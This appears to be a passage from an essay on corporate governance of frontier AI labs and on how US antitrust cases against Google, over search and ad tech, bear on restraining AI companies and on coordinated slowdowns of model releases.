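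The OpenAI Foundation still formally controls OpenAI, but nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation's directors would have to act against themselves to restrain the company. At Anthropic, the founders hold a majority of the general vote, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses most of the directors. The trustees are therefore better placed than OpenAI's directors to act against management. However, they have not faced a public test like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023, and when Anthropic described the trust that year, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent.

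Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half of Alphabet's votes through special shares. So competition has divided power over frontier AI among several small groups. This gives some protection against a dictatorship by any one of them, but it has not made any of them accountable to the public.

### Antitrust law as another restraint

In his 2015 essay, Alexander expected the government to break up any company that monopolised AI, as it had threatened to do with Microsoft. The American cases against Google show how hard it is to break up a company, though they are not about AI models.

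In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search. A year later he refused to make it sell Chrome, its web browser. He banned exclusive distribution deals, including for Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep paying Apple and others to make Google their default search engine. The existence of rivals helped Google avoid a harsher order. Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, since companies such as OpenAI were now better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been for decades.

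Both sides have appealed. The government wants the court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the part of the remedy that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states warn that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with money from its past misconduct, as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict and argues that it competed on merit, according to the filing quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

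The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that they are still arguing in the lower court over how to carry out Mehta's order, and that Google accuses the government of demanding more than he intended.

The second case concerns the technology that places adverts on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in 2025 that Google had broken the law there too. On 2 September 2026 she ordered changes to the business but refused to break it up, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). She considered a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports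 that American enforcers have now failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies. Google has appealed, and it wants to postpone the trial of a separate case in New York in which publishers are seeking damages, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

A court can order Google to do things that no competitor could make it do, such as handing over search data. But the government filed the search case in October 2020, and more than six years later the parties are still waiting for the appeal. ChatGPT, by contrast, changed Google's plans within weeks. The appeal could still affect Google's AI funding, most of which comes from Search. If the court banned payments for default placement, Google would save billions of dollars a year at first but might lose searches, and the advertising income they bring, to competitors.

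Antitrust law can also hinder efforts to slow the race. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be doing if they agreed to delay their next models. Unless a government organises or exempts the delay, each company can safely slow down only on its own, as Anthropic did in November.
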